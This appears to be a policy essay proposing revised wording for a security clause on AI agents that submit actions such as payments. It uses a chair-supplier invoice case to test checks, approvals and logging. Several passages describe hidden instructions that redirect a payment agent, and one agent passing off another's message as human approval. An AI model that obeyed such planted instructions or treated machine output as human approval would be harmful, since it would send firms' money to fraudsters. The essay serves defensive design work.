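When *one agent instructs another*, the first version covers both too much and too little. Suppose one agent reads invoices and labels them "verified", and a second agent pays them. Storing a label changes data, so the software has to check every label, even though no harm can follow until the second agent orders a payment. But the first version doesn't stop the second agent from treating a message from the first, such as "approved by finance", as if a person had sent it.

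It makes more sense to let one operator's agents exchange messages freely and to apply the clause to whatever leaves the group. If a company's agent orders forty more chairs from a supplier's agent, the order has left the group, so the company has to check it. The supplier has to check what its own agent does in response. An AI system's output should never count as a person's approval. The log should connect the payment to the request that started the work, or an investigator will find only an instruction from another machine.

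### The revised wording

These cases change four of the seven parts. The trigger now reads:

> 1\. *Trigger.* This clause applies when software submits an AI system's output to a connected system and the submission changes data, money, access, software or equipment, or discloses information to anyone who did not already have it. It applies even if a person approves the action first. It does not apply when:
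> (a) a person submits the output after seeing all of it and having the chance to change it;
> (b) the effects stay inside a sandbox that has no credentials and no network connection; or
> (c) the output goes only to another AI system of the same System Operator, in which case the clause applies to what that system submits.

The requirement also needs to state the minimum that the check must cover. Under the first version, a company could pass the audit with a single rule that every payment must be greater than zero.

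> 3\. *Check.* Add: The rules shall compare the action's target, its size and the reason for it each with a record that the AI system cannot change without a person's approval. If no such record exists, the rules shall limit the number of actions in a stated period.
>
> 4\. *Approval.* Add: The list shall include the first transfer to a new or changed recipient, any change to a record that the check relies on, and any disclosure of confidential data outside the organisation. The System Operator shall count related actions together. A person may review an action afterwards if waiting would cause greater harm and the System Operator can reverse the action. The System Operator shall set a deadline for that review and tell the people affected how to challenge the action. An AI system's output is not an approval.
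>
> 5\. *Record.* Add: The log shall link each action to the request that led to it, even if the request passed through other AI systems.

This provision is far longer than any in the ETSI standard, where most are one or two sentences. The exceptions should still stay in the provision, because the accompanying guide isn't binding and an exception placed there wouldn't protect a company from a strict auditor. Examples, such as how a bank might set the limit on frozen accounts, belong in the guide.

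### The chair payment under the revised clause

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions change the supplier's account and order the payment | The change waits for a person under part 4, and so does the first payment to the new account |
| An email simply gives a false account number | The account differs from the supplier's record, so part 3 blocks the payment |
| The system mistakes a reminder for a new invoice | No unpaid order supports the payment, so part 3 blocks it |
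| A supplier splits an £18,000 invoice into four | Part 4 requires the company to add them up, and a person reviews the total |
| The supplier delivers thirty chairs and a warehouse worker signs for forty | The company pays for forty |
| The fraudster persuades the approver that the new account is genuine | The company pays the fraudster |

The clause fails in the last two rows because the record or the approver is wrong. A stricter clause could require a second approver or a manual count of every delivery, but a company needs these ordinary controls against fraud and mistakes just as much when a clerk pays the invoices.

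The fourth row depends on a judgement about what counts as "related actions". The term clearly includes four invoices from one supplier on one day, but auditors might disagree about whether it includes four invoices over two months. The company can reduce the doubt by setting a period in its own rules, such as a week, and the auditor can then ask whether a week is long enough.

The same parts apply to the invoice-scoring version of the system. This version makes no tool calls, but its score causes the accounting software to submit a payment. The check compares that payment with the same order and supplier record.

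### The cost to small firms

In the UK consultation, 62 per cent of the 65 organisations that answered expected the Code to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few supplied figures when the government asked. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may well be true on average, but without figures nobody can say whether it is true for a firm with six employees.

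Human approval is probably the clause's largest running cost. If the chair company's clerk spends an hour a day on three high-impact requests, and an hour costs £20, the company pays £5,000 over 250 working days, roughly the cost of one misdirected payment. Without the AI system, the company would pay for more of the clerk's time, since someone would have to process all 14 invoices a day, but with the approvals it saves less than the vendor advertised.

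The check costs each firm less if a vendor builds it for many customers. If the software costs £60,000 to write and test, a vendor with 600 customers can recover that at £100 each, while a firm that commissions its own system pays the whole amount. This is another reason to give the duty in part 3 to the Developer. The vendor can also supply test cases and a report of its results, so that each customer has to test only its own rules. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a certification scheme, which would help in the same way.

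Many small firms also lack the staff to write good rules. Respondents warned of a shortage of people with AI security skills. The government's later study found a significant number of companies selling services that match the Code, but small firms still have to pay for them. Sensible default rules from the vendor, such as a daily payment limit and a list of actions that need approval, would help these firms more than a visit from a consultant.

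Two people can run an agent that sends 10,000 emails a day or manages payments for fifty clients, so exempting firms below a certain size would be simple but would exempt some systems that can do serious harm. A false instruction harms the account owner just as much when the sender is a small firm. The tiers already reduce the burden for firms whose systems do little harm. A hairdresser whose AI system only moves appointments within a calendar needs narrow permissions, a few fixed rules and a log, all of which the vendor can provide.

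A small firm may not need an AI system with access to its bank account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including cutting low-value processes. A firm with ten invoices a month could have the AI system read them and prepare a list. The owner could then check the list against the orders and enter the payments at the bank. The clause would not apply to those payments, and the work would take the owner perhaps half an hour.
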